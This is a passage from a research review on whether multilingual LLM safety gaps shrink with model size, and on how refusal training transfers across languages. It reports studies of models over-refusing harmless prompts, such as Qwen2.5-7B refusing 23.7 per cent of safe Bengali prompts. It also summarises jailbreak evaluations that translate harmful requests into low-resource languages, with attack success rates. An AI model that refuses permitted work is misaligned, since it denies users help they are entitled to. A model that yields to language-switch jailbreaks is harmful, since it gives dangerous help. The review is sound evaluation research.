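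Their explanation for the results in individual languages is also doubtful. They attribute Norwegian's low overall rate to poor instruction-following, but Finnish, another language with relatively few speakers, had the highest rate.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tests the incompetence explanation more directly. The models could fetch an English web page that contained the harmful information. In a separate test, they had to write an English summary of each request's aim. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could do this for 99.2 per cent of the English requests, but for only 10.0 to 48.4 per cent of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

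After fetching the page, these models gave harmful answers in 64.3 per cent of cases in English and 52.7 per cent in the four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed at about 25 per cent, while unusable answers rose from 8.2 per cent in English to 22.0 per cent in the lower-resource languages. The study then compared the same requests in English and in the lower-resource languages, excluding requests about copyright. Where the models had understood the lower-resource version, the harmful rate was about the same as in English (71.0 per cent, against 67.9). Where they had not, it was lower than in English (53.7 per cent, against 63.8). It probably stayed that high because the page supplied the harmful material even when the model did not understand the request.

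In four closed models, which understood far more of the requests, the harmful rate instead rose from 46.5 per cent in English to 60.7 per cent in the lower-resource languages. These languages therefore looked less safe than English in the stronger group, although they had looked safer in the weaker one. The groups also differ in their training and safety measures, so comprehension may not be the only reason.

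### Errors in translation and scoring

A harmful request can lose its harmful meaning in translation. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, had a model label prompts as harmful or benign in English and in 11 translations. After translation, the label changed to benign for 6.7 per cent of the prompts the model had labelled harmful in English. Some of these changes were labelling errors, since the model's labels matched the original ones on only 88.7 per cent of the English prompts.

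The effect of a bad translation on a safety score depends on the measure. If the translation makes a harmful request harmless and the model gives a harmless answer, the attack success rate falls but the compliance rate rises. The same error can therefore hide a safety gap in one study and exaggerate it in another.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* reports that human testers got harmful answers more often than automated methods did. The increase was 20.0 percentage points in Afrikaans, 12.7 in Zulu, 12.3 in Xhosa and 1 in Swahili. The study concludes that poor translation had been limiting the attacks. But human testers can also adapt their approach during a conversation, so better wording may not explain the whole increase.

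Judging the answers introduces further errors. When Shi and colleagues validated GPT-5 as a judge, it agreed with human raters on 95.8 per cent of answers in English and 91.4 per cent in Finnish. In the study of models that fetched web pages, GPT-4o's score on a five-point scale exactly matched a native speaker's for 85 per cent of answers in English, 81 per cent in Chinese and 78 per cent in Hindi. Agreement did not decline on a statistic that gives partial credit for near misses, so the extra disagreements in Hindi were probably small.

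Native speakers did not check the harm scores in that study's four lower-resource languages, where errors are more likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* cites earlier findings that automated judges are least consistent in such languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) did compare GPT-4o's verdicts with those of bilingual reviewers in 12 South Asian languages, and found agreement of about 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

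Many researchers translate answers into English before judging them. This helps a judge that reads Igbo badly, but a translation program may turn nonsense into a fluent sentence or lose the harmful part of an answer. In the web-page study, labels for original and back-translated answers agreed 72.4 to 94.7 per cent of the time in the lower-resource languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the costs of safety training across languages, found that back-translation changed its average scores by at most 0.07, although individual judgments correlated at only about 0.8. Averages may therefore be fairly reliable even when many individual labels are not.

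A coherence filter, which counts an answer as harmful only if it is relevant and makes sense, can greatly change a result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani and gave them to three open models. When any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, the attack success rate was 96.0 per cent. With a stricter judge, which also scored how specific and convincing each answer was, the rate was 2.7 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

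Filters also make mistakes. Anyanwu and colleagues report that their annotators disagreed on 3.1 to 9.6 per cent of the scores for comprehension and helpfulness. Vague answers are particularly hard to classify, because a vague answer may be an evasion rather than a language failure. When the web-page study's weaker models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, 51.5 per cent of their harmless answers counted as language failures. Without the vague answers, the figure was 34.5 per cent.

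### When a model refuses too much

Refusing harmless requests can also make a model look safe. Al Sahili and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B had a harmfulness score of 6.5 out of 100 in English and 1.4 in Bengali, so by that measure it was safer in Bengali. But it refused 23.7 per cent of safe prompts in Bengali, compared with 6.4 per cent in English, and its accuracy on a mathematics test was 61 per cent in Bengali, compared with 74 per cent in English. The lower harmfulness score probably reflects a mixture of excessive caution and weaker ability.

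The refusal rate for unsafe prompts can be just as misleading on its own. The same model refused 83.9 per cent of unsafe prompts in Hindi and 81.5 per cent in English, but it was worse in Hindi at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. It also refused 19.8 per cent of the safe Hindi prompts, so the gap between its two refusal rates was 64 points, compared with 75 in English.

Over-refusal does not always increase as a language's resources decline. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that Llama 2 models generally refused more harmless requests in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. Researchers therefore have to measure over-refusal separately for each model and language.

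### What a comparison of model sizes needs

To compare model sizes fairly, researchers should use identical training data and report refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant answers separately for each language. Readers can then calculate the attack success rate both for all requests and for only those the model understood.

Comprehension needs a separate test, such as asking the model to restate the request, because a short refusal doesn't show whether the model understood. The fairest comparison uses only the requests that both models understood. In the example of 100 requests, the larger model understood 30 that the smaller one did not. Those 30 may be unusually hard or easy to recognise as harmful, so including them for only one model could make the scores differ for reasons unrelated to the models' tendency to refuse.

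Both models should also receive matched harmless requests, to show whether the larger one has become better at recognising harm or just more cautious. Native speakers should check the translations even when both models receive the same ones, because a larger model may understand a garbled request that a smaller one cannot. They should also check a sample of each model's answers, because a judge may be accurate on the larger model's fluent answers but unreliable on the smaller model's broken ones.

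The limit on answer length can also distort safety scores. Al Sahili and colleagues allowed the same number of tokens in every language, which cut off more of the non-English answers, and a harmful answer that stops early may look harmless.

Finally, both models need the same number of attempts at each request. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

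1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1 per cent success rate has about a 60 per cent chance of working at least once in 90 attempts.

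## Does the gap shrink as models grow?

Developers often release a model in several sizes at once. Comparing these sizes is the best available test of scale, because the models usually share most of their pretraining text and safety training. Much of the evidence about scale instead comes from comparing model generations, which also differ in their training data.

### Three generations of Qwen vision models

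Shi and colleagues conclude from Lingua-SafetyBench, their test of harmful requests with images, that scaling makes models safer overall but widens the gap between languages. They tested seven of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, from three generations. The table gives the average attack success rates for text-led requests, in which the harm lies mainly in the words.

| Generation | Sizes tested | English and Chinese | Other eight languages | Gap in points |
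|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 2B, 7B | 67.77% | 70.27% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B, 7B | 49.65% | 56.64% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B, 4B, 8B | 23.79% | 35.70% | 11.9 |

The gap also grew as a ratio, from 1.04 to 1.5. The rate in the other eight languages still halved, so people writing in them were much safer with the newest models. The models refused fewer than 2 per cent of harmless requests in either group of languages, so they did not become safer by refusing everything. With a second judge, Qwen-Guard, the three gaps were 3.8, 7.9 and 12.7 points.

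Size can't explain this growth, because the models in each row average between 4.5 and 5 billion parameters. Only the generation changed.

None of the other eight languages (Arabic, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish) is low-resource by Deng's cut-off of 0.1 per cent of Common Crawl. A Chinese developer with customers abroad is most likely to do its safety training in English and Chinese. The widening gap therefore fits the view that each language needs its own safety data, although Shi and colleagues have no direct evidence about the data Alibaba used.

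Better comprehension may have contributed. When the harm was mainly in the image, Qwen2-VL's rate of harmful answers was 7.7 points higher in English and Chinese than in the other languages. The difference shrank to 0.4 points in Qwen2.5-VL, and in Qwen3-VL the other languages were worse by 3.5 points. The rate of harmful answers in the other languages rose from 35.9 to 37.4 per cent, then fell to 29.8. We would expect this if the models became better at reading the images in those languages before they became better at refusing. Shi and colleagues did not test comprehension separately, so this remains a guess.

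### Larger Qwen models within a generation

The same study contains some real comparisons of size. For Qwen2-VL, Shi and colleagues report the larger model's results and the average of the two models, so the smaller model's results can be calculated. The 2-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 73.6 per cent of text-led requests in English and Chinese and 73.9 per cent in the other languages. The 7-billion-parameter model's rates were 62.0 and 66.6 per cent. The larger model was safer in both groups, but the gap grew from 0.4 to 4.6 points.

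Finnish, with a rate of 77.2 per cent, accounts for about a third of the larger model's gap. Russian had a lower rate (58.7 per cent) than English (60.5 per cent). The gap between the two groups is therefore a poor guide to the rate for any one language.

In all three generations, the rate on the whole test fell proportionally more in English and Chinese than in the other languages as model size increased. The difference in proportional reduction was 3.7 percentage points in Qwen2-VL, 6.1 in Qwen2.5-VL and 13.5 in Qwen3-VL. With Qwen-Guard as the judge, the differences were 1.1, 6.6 and 5.5 points, so the direction was consistent but the amount depended heavily on the judge.

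Shi and colleagues also tested two much larger Qwen models. The table compares them with the averages for the small models of the same generation, again on text-led requests.

| Models | English and Chinese | Other eight languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B and 7B | 49.65% | 56.64% | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 23.67% | 26.50% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B to 8B | 23.79% | 35.70% | 11.9 |
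| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 14.33% | 34.67% | 20.3 |

As model size increased, the gap shrank in Qwen2.5-VL but grew in the next generation, Qwen3-VL. In Qwen2.5-VL, both rates fell by more than half. In Qwen3-VL, the rate fell by two-fifths in English and Chinese but hardly changed in the other languages.

The figures for the larger models are less certain than those for the small ones. Shi and colleagues don't state how many prompts the larger models received, but every percentage matches a whole number of answers out of 150, which suggests 150 text-led prompts per language, compared with 5,100 in the full test. If so, each gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the gap in the 72-billion-parameter model could be zero or as large as in the smaller models in its family. The gap's growth in Qwen3-VL is too large to be chance, unless the sample happened to contain unusual prompts.

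Among other developers' models, the gap varies widely despite their similar sizes. On text-led requests, Google's Gemma-3-12B was 7.2 points worse in English and Chinese than in the other languages. InternVL3.5-8B was better in English and Chinese by 1.3 points, Llama-3.2-V (11 billion parameters) by 2.2 points, and MiniCPM-V-4.5 (about 8 billion) by 8.9 points.

None of these gaps applies directly to ordinary text chatbots. When Shi and colleagues removed the images from the text-led requests, the average gap in three models grew from 4.1 to 9.0 points, because the rate fell more in English and Chinese than in the other languages.

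### Qwen2.5 at three sizes

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Multilingual Collaborative Defense for Large Language Models*. They mainly study a method for training safety prompts, but they also tested three text-only Qwen2.5 models without any safety prompt. They used Google Translate to translate the first 100 requests from AdvBench and the 100 in MaliciousInstruct, both English sets. Each test has 100 requests, so each figure in the table is both the number and the percentage of harmful answers.

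| Language | AdvBench: 3B | 7B | 14B | MaliciousInstruct: 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 1 | 0 | 35 | 8 | 1 |
| Danish | 34 | 9 | 1 | 37 | 16 | 2 |
| Korean | 17 | 3 | 1 | 31 | 11 | 2 |
| Greek | 36 | 17 | 4 | 27 | 12 | 3 |
| Irish | 46 | 57 | 59 | 29 | 40 | 30 |

Alibaba's models provide the best evidence that scale can close the gap. On AdvBench, the gap between Danish and English fell from 31 points to 1 as the models grew, and the gap between Greek and English fell from 33 to 4. Size is the most likely reason because the models belong to the same generation, although Alibaba may also have trained the larger ones more thoroughly on safety.

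Irish did not improve. With 100 requests, the rise from 46 to 59 per cent could be chance, but there is no sign of the steep fall seen in the other languages. Irish has far less text on the web than Danish, Korean or Greek, so the result fits the idea that scale can't make up for missing text. A supporter of scale could reply that Irish needs a model with more than 14 billion parameters. Atil's team compared two of the same models and found a similar split, with harmful answers falling in Bengali and rising in Swahili.

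The Irish figures may also include some nonsense answers counted as harmful. Li and colleagues judged the answers with Llama-Guard-2, a safety classifier that they checked in English, Danish and Greek but not in Irish. One example they list as harmful, from a different model, is an Irish answer that only repeats the request in pieces. If many of the Qwen answers were like this, the models were failing to understand Irish rather than giving dangerous help in it.

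The judge made errors in the other languages too. It recognised 89 per cent of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct in English, 66 per cent in Greek and 63 per cent in Danish. Li and colleagues tested the judge on requests, not answers, but a judge that misses harmful Danish requests probably misses some harmful Danish answers, which would make all the Danish rates too low. Such misses could explain the improvement with size only if the judge missed more of the larger models' harmful answers.

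### How Neuwinger and colleagues built MSafeTemp

Neuwinger and colleagues compared the most languages. They left the harmful words blank when translating each request because language models often refuse to translate harmful requests.

The process started with 200 English requests from HarmBench. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, replaced the harmful words in each request with labelled blanks, and a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked that the result still made sense. Gemma then translated the sentence around the blanks, and GPT-OSS checked the translation and the position of the blanks. Each sentence was also paraphrased twice, giving three versions, or frames, of each request in each language.

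Gemma filled each frame with up to five sets of harmful terms, written directly in the target language. A final check removed versions that had lost their harmful meaning or read badly. The team also filled the frames with harmless terms to measure over-refusal on sentences of nearly the same form. The HarmBench part of the collection has 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. A second part, for 44 languages, includes a test set based on 500 requests from WildGuardMix, many of which use role-play or other framing.

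English requests go through the same process, apart from translation, so there are two English baselines, the original requests and the rebuilt ones. The rebuilt requests are the fairer comparison because they have the same frames and number of versions as the translated ones. The original baseline also uses only 200 answers per model, so a rate of 8.5 per cent means 17 harmful answers.

The model that judged the answers, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, comes from the same family as one of the models tested. Gemma wrote the prompts and was also tested. Neuwinger and colleagues repeated the judging on 5,000 answers with two models from another family, and the main results kept the same direction.

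### Eight open models in up to 60 languages

The table gives the HarmBench results. The last column is the share of harmless requests that each model refused.

| Model | English, original | English, rebuilt | Translated | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
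| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

The first two Apertus models are the only pair here that differ mainly in size. The larger one was slightly safer in rebuilt English but less safe in translation, so the gap grew from 3.3 to 7.7 points. On WildGuardMix requests, it grew from 6.2 to 11.0 points. Scale therefore widened the gap in both tests, although the larger model did better than the smaller one on HarmBench requests with local names.

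The results by language don't follow the amount of text available. Between the smaller and the larger Apertus model, the rate rose from 10.4 to 24.0 per cent in Hungarian, from 11.2 to 21.5 in Croatian and from 10.1 to 19.9 in Bulgarian. In the five African languages tested (Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu), the average rose only from 10.0 to 10.4 per cent. The larger model may be good enough at Hungarian to give more harmful help in it, but Neuwinger and colleagues did not measure comprehension. Apertus's training data is public, so researchers could check how much Hungarian text and how many Hungarian refusals it contains.

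Apertus-v1.5-8B has no more parameters than the older model, but its average rate in translation was 1.9 per cent, less than a fifth of the older model's, and the average gap halved. In the five African languages, however, its average was still 9.5 per cent, and in Yoruba the rate rose from 9.6 to 15.5 per cent. Because the rate in English had fallen almost to zero, the gap for these five languages grew from 3.2 to 9.2 points. This increase is easy to miss in an average over dozens of languages, most of them European.

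The newer model also refused a quarter of the requests labelled harmless. That figure is probably too high, because human raters agreed with the label for only 65 per cent of these requests. GPT-OSS-20B had almost no gap but refused nearly a third of the requests labelled harmless, and that figure is probably too high for the same reason.

On HarmBench, Qwen3.5-27B gave few harmful answers and few unnecessary refusals. Its rate of harmful answers was highest in Zulu, at 1.2 per cent. The rate was 0.2 per cent in Irish, the language in which the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had done so badly in Li's tests. Size is only one possible reason for that improvement, since the newer model also comes from a later generation and was tested with different requests and a different judge. On the harder WildGuardMix set, Qwen3.5-27B refused 17.0 per cent of the harmless requests, so some of its safety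 there may come from caution.

Olmo-3.1-32B is slightly larger than Qwen3.5-27B and did just as well in English, but its rate in other languages ranged from 2.4 per cent in French to more than 25 per cent in Albanian and Bengali.

Neuwinger and colleagues describe Llama-3.3-70B as most vulnerable in English, but this is true only on average. Its rate was higher in 15 languages, including Yoruba (16.0 per cent), Nepali (15.7) and Japanese (14.5), than in the rebuilt English requests. Very low rates in languages such as Dutch (0.4) and Spanish (0.5) pulled the average down. Llama's gap is therefore negative on average but positive in most of the African languages.

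### Leading closed models

Larger, commercially leading models had uneven results as early as 2024. Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, tested five of them in the 24 official languages of the European Union, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each. They then estimated how the chance of accepting a harmful request depends on a language's share of Common Crawl:

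P(accept) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log share))

A negative value of b means that a model accepts more harmful requests in languages with less text. The value was −0.15 for GPT-4o and −0.19 for Mistral Large 2, both statistically significant. If the logarithms are natural, the odds of accepting a harmful request in a language with a hundredth as much text as another would be twice as high for GPT-4o and 2.4 times as high for Mistral.

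Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 both had non-significant values of −0.10, but they accepted so few harmful requests that the test could easily have missed a real gap. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a non-significant value of 0.06. It was the only Meta model tested, so we can't tell whether a smaller version would have done worse. Translation added some noise. Kanepajs and colleagues examined 19 Latvian requests that models had accepted, and two had become harmless in translation.

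*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares the safety scores of 14 models on 670 English prompts with their scores on 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, the maximum, on both sets, so neither had a gap between languages on these prompts. The results don't show how the models behave in languages that weren't tested, such as Igbo and Zulu.

Because the combined score includes English, it makes any gap look smaller than it is. The average for the other three languages is

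other languages = (4 × combined score − English score) ÷ 3

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so its average in the other three languages was about 0.49. The gap is therefore about 0.16, larger than the 0.12 difference between the two published scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger and more expensive model of the same generation, the gap was only about 0.04. The smaller gap may be a benefit of size, but Google doesn't publish either model's parameter count, and Pro was no safer than Flash in English.

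Among the open models on the list, the gap doesn't consistently shrink with size. Llama 3 8B had a gap of about 0.11 and Llama 3.3 70B had none, but they also differ in generation. Qwen3-235B, with more than three times as many parameters as the larger Llama, had a gap of about 0.09. DeepSeek's two models scored slightly better on the combined set than in English.

Shi and colleagues found a less reassuring result for Gemini-3. It gave harmful answers to 14.7 per cent of text-led requests in English and Chinese, and to 28.1 per cent in the other eight languages. The larger models were apparently tested on a smaller sample, but the 13.4-point difference is still well outside the margin of error. Poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation, because all eight languages are widely used and we would expect a leading model to understand them. The images may have made the requests harder to refuse,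 since in Lee's text-only tests recent closed models were slightly safer in Korean than in English.

### Filters and system cards

A closed chatbot may also use separate classifiers that block a request before the model answers it, or an answer before the user sees it. The share of requests that produce a visible harmful answer is then

visible rate = model's rate × (1 − share of harmful cases blocked)

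Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of requests in both English and Telugu, and a filter blocks 90 per cent of those answers in English but only 50 per cent in Telugu. Users would then see harmful answers to 1 per cent of requests in English and 5 per cent in Telugu. The product has a gap even though the model has none, and making the model larger would not necessarily fix it. A filter that worked equally well in both languages could also make a large gap in the model look small.

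The Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the filters or both, and recommends testing them separately. When Shi and colleagues had Gemini-3 review its own answers and withhold harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers over the whole test fell from 19.7 to 16.7 per cent in English and Chinese and from 25.3 to 19.7 per cent in the other languages. This roughly halved the gap between the two groups, from 5.7 to 3.0 percentage points, without changing the model.

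Developers' summaries of their own tests can't show whether the gap shrinks as models grow if they combine languages. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and some of the lowest over-refusal of any recent model, but these are overall results. A model could score 98 per cent overall while failing every request in less well-covered languages, if those requests made up only 2 per cent of the test.

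Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a multilingual test with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested five categories of harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, protection against attempts to defeat refusals was consistently the weakest, especially outside English. Automated judges also disagreed substantially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. This disagreement matters for results such as those in *AIR-BENCH Live*, which uses a language model as the judge.

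### What size explains

The comparisons within one generation show different changes in the gap partly because the starting rate in English varies. Qwen2.5's 3-billion-parameter model already refused 97 per cent of the AdvBench requests in English, so a larger model could hardly improve on that, and any progress in Danish had to narrow the gap. On MaliciousInstruct, the same small model gave harmful answers to 35 per cent of the requests in English and 29 per cent in Irish. At 14 billion parameters, the English rate fell to 1 per cent while the Irish rate barely changed, at 30 per cent, so the gap went from −6 to 29 points.

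Size therefore seems to help most in languages that a model has already learned reasonably well. English tends to benefit first, which widens the gap. Once English has little room to improve, languages such as Danish and Greek can catch up. For languages with very little text, none of the same-generation comparisons of Qwen2.5 or Apertus shows a clear benefit from more parameters. The Qwen2.5 comparisons stop at 14 billion parameters. In the Apertus pair, the larger model did worse than the smaller one in Hungarian and Croatian.

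Training matters more than size among the models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested. Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B and Olmo-3.1-32B are nearly the same size, but their HarmBench gaps, measured with the rebuilt English requests, were 0.1, −1.8 and 13.5 points. The two Apertus models differ ninefold in size, but their gaps differ by only 4.4 points. Neuwinger and colleagues attribute a model's gap mainly to how its developers aligned it rather than to its size. Their results are stronger evidence against size as the main cause than for alignment, because the models also differ in how much text they were trained on in each language.

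*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyses 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations in ten languages. It considers weak model ability, bad translation and concepts that don't carry over between languages, and also concludes that several connected mechanisms produce the gap. Separating them takes training experiments, such as the one with two sizes of Llama model in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*.

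## Does safety training in one language protect the others?

The more that refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, the less safety data developers need in languages such as Latvian or Swahili. Researchers measure this by training a model on refusals in one language and testing it in others. When Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on English refusals, it made no difference in the low-resource languages. Later experiments have mostly used a newer training method, and their results are more encouraging.

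### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback that needs no separate reward model.

It relies on a mathematical fact about reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. The best possible outcome is a model whose probability for each answer is proportional to

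p_old(answer) × e^(R ÷ β)

where R is the reward model's score for the answer, p_old is the probability before this training and β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the score gives

R = β log(p_new(answer) ÷ p_old(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

A reward model learns from the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the chatbot itself:

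loss = −log σ(β log(p_new(chosen) ÷ p_old(chosen)) − β log(p_new(rejected) ÷ p_old(rejected)))

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. As before, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update.

One real training pair has a question in Slovenian about filing a false insurance claim. The chosen answer refuses, and the rejected answer starts to explain how. Before training, p_new equals p_old, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the refusal a hundred times as likely and the harmful answer a hundredth as likely, then with β at 0.1 the input to σ is 0.1 × (4.61 + 4.61) = 0.92. The output of σ is then 0.72, and the loss falls to 0.34.

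This calculation involves only Slovenian. If the training also changes the model's answers in Latvian, it must be because the model uses some of the same weights for both languages.

### Less toxic text in seventeen languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported an early success in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They applied DPO to several models using 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then tested the models in 17 languages, generating 25 continuations for each of about 1,000 prompts per language. The average share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8 to 3.9 per cent for mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2 to 20.1 per cent for Llama 3 8B. The larger models improved less, but this is little evidence about the effect of size because training adjusted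 fewer than 2 per cent of their parameters.

Researchers traced the effect in mGPT to 36 neurons that they had identified with English text. These neurons made toxic words more likely in several languages, and English training made them less active across languages. Suppressing the neurons directly, without any training, also reduced average toxicity, from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is good evidence that languages share a mechanism for producing toxic words, but it doesn't show that they share one for refusing requests.

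English safety training reduced toxicity more in some languages than in others. The best predictor of the reduction was how similarly mGPT represented a language and English. The test of similarity was whether, for a sentence in, say, Korean, the English sentence with the closest internal representation was its translation. Accuracy on this test had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. The amount of pretraining text in a language may therefore limit how much English safety training helps in that language.

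Li, Yong and Bach contrast their result with the earlier failures to transfer refusals. A model can avoid toxic words without working out what a user wants, so reducing toxicity may be easier than teaching refusals. The three researchers also did not test any low-resource languages, because their toxicity classifier did not support them.

### Two model sizes and four language mixtures

The most informative experiment on refusals is *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, because it varies both model size and the languages of the safety data. Its dataset, RefusEU, covers twelve European languages. English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese are the high-resource group. The study labels Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian low-resource without giving a cut-off. It uses the label loosely, since Polish would be high-resource by Deng's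 cut-off.

A language model wrote harmful questions directly in each language, across 14 categories of harm, and the team kept those that two safety classifiers both labelled unsafe. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the chosen answers, which are all refusals, and a version of the same model with its refusals disabled wrote the rejected ones. A reviewer checked English translations of 100 pairs per language. All the chosen answers in this sample were safe, but the share of rejected answers that were dangerous ranged from 57 per cent in German to 96 per cent in Polish.

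The team started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which an outside developer had removed the refusal direction, using Arditi and colleagues' method. They then trained both models with DPO on four language mixtures. Each language contributed 2,889 pairs, so the mixtures differ in size as well as in language. The test has 1,400 harmful questions per language. Each cell below gives the average attack success rate for high-resource languages, then for low-resource ones.

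| Model version | Training pairs | 8B | 8B gap in points | 70B | 70B gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original | – | 2.0% / 18.5% | 16.5 | 1.6% / 4.4% | 2.8 |
| Refusals removed | – | 59.8% / 59.0% | −0.8 | 67.2% / 68.7% | 1.5 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% / 3.3% | 1.5 | 1.2% / 9.1% | 7.9 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% / 3.9% | 1.3 | 0.6% / 5.2% | 4.6 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% / 2.9% | 1.5 | 1.2% / 2.9% | 1.7 |
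| All twelve, balanced | 34,668 | 1.1% / 6.0% | 4.9 | 0.2% / 0.8% | 0.6 |

Different rows of this table support different explanations. The results for Meta's original models suggest that scale matters, since the gap falls from 16.5 points at 8 billion parameters to 2.8 at 70 billion. The attack success rate falls from 34.6 to 5.6 per cent in Latvian and from 33.7 to 7.4 per cent in Slovenian. The gap also narrows in the same study's unmodified Qwen2.5 models, from about 11 points at 7 billion parameters to about 1 at 14 billion, calculated from the rates for each language.

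English-only training reverses the order, giving the 70B model the wider gap, at 7.9 points compared with 1.5 for the smaller model. Balanced training reduces the 70B model's gap to 0.6 points. If language competence were all that mattered, English refusals should have carried over better in the 70B model, which is more competent in Slovenian and Latvian. This result fits the view that each language needs its own safety data.

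The smaller model's results support a shared mechanism. Its rate in the six low-resource languages fell from 59.0 to 3.3 per cent, well below the 18.5 per cent of Meta's original model, even though its safety training included no examples in those languages.

The study concludes that English-only training isn't enough, which seems right for the 70B model. It also calls balanced training the best option for both sizes, but its figures for the 8B model contradict this. Averaged over all twelve languages, the 8B model's rate was 3.5 per cent after balanced training, 2.5 per cent after English-only training and 2.1 per cent after training on everything except English.

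### Why the smaller model did better with English alone

Part of the answer may be that the 8B model stopped replying in the user's language. After English-only training, it replied in the same language to only about half of the questions in the six low-resource languages, and to only 23 per cent of questions in Slovak. The 70B model almost always replied in the user's language. The smaller model probably switched to English, the language in which it had just learned to refuse, which would have made refusing easier. GPT-OSS-20B, the safest of the unmodified models in the study, also almost always refuses in English, using the same sentence each time. These refusals count as safe, but they are less useful to someone who reads only Slovak.

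Switching to English can't fully explain the results. The 8B model answered 76 per cent of Polish questions in Polish, yet Polish had the lowest attack success rate of the six languages.

The smaller model may also have become worse at the low-resource languages. Its average correctness score on simple harmless tasks in these languages fell from 2.1 out of 5 to 1.1 after English-only training. The scores come from only 50 prompts per language, and one set appears in two different tables, so they may contain errors. If the decline is real, the attack success rate could be low partly because the model answers poorly.

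The two starting models may also differ in more than size. The smaller one's name, NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, suggests that it was modified in other ways besides having its refusal direction removed.

### Was it the languages or the amount of data?

Balanced training used twelve times as many examples as English-only training, so the 70B model's improvement could come from the amount of data. The high-resource mixture had six times as many examples as the English-only mixture, but none in the low-resource languages, and it reduced the rate in those languages from 9.1 to 5.2 per cent. Adding the six low-resource languages doubled the data and reduced the rate to 0.8 per cent. The doubling helped more than the sixfold increase, which would be odd if only the amount of data mattered, so own-language data is the more natural explanation.

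However, the study reports only one run for each mixture, and the results vary in ways that are hard to explain. When the team left English out of the balanced mixture, the 70B model's rate in Polish rose from 0.6 to 8.3 per cent, even though the mixture still contained all the Polish examples. After English-only training, about 60 per cent of the 70B model's harmful answers in low-resource languages were in Slovak and Slovenian. Its rate was 13.5 per cent in Slovak but only 3.2 per cent in Czech, a very similar language. Differences of a few percentage points between mixtures may therefore be due to chance.

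The team also ran a fairer comparison on the 8B model, training it on one language at a time with the same number of examples for each. The table shows the attack success rates for the low-resource languages.

| Language | In that language, after training on English | In that language, after training on it | In English, after training on that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 2.0% | 3.4% | 12.0% |
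| Czech | 2.4% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Slovak | 3.6% | 5.0% | 17.6% |
| Slovenian | 2.1% | 1.6% | 18.2% |
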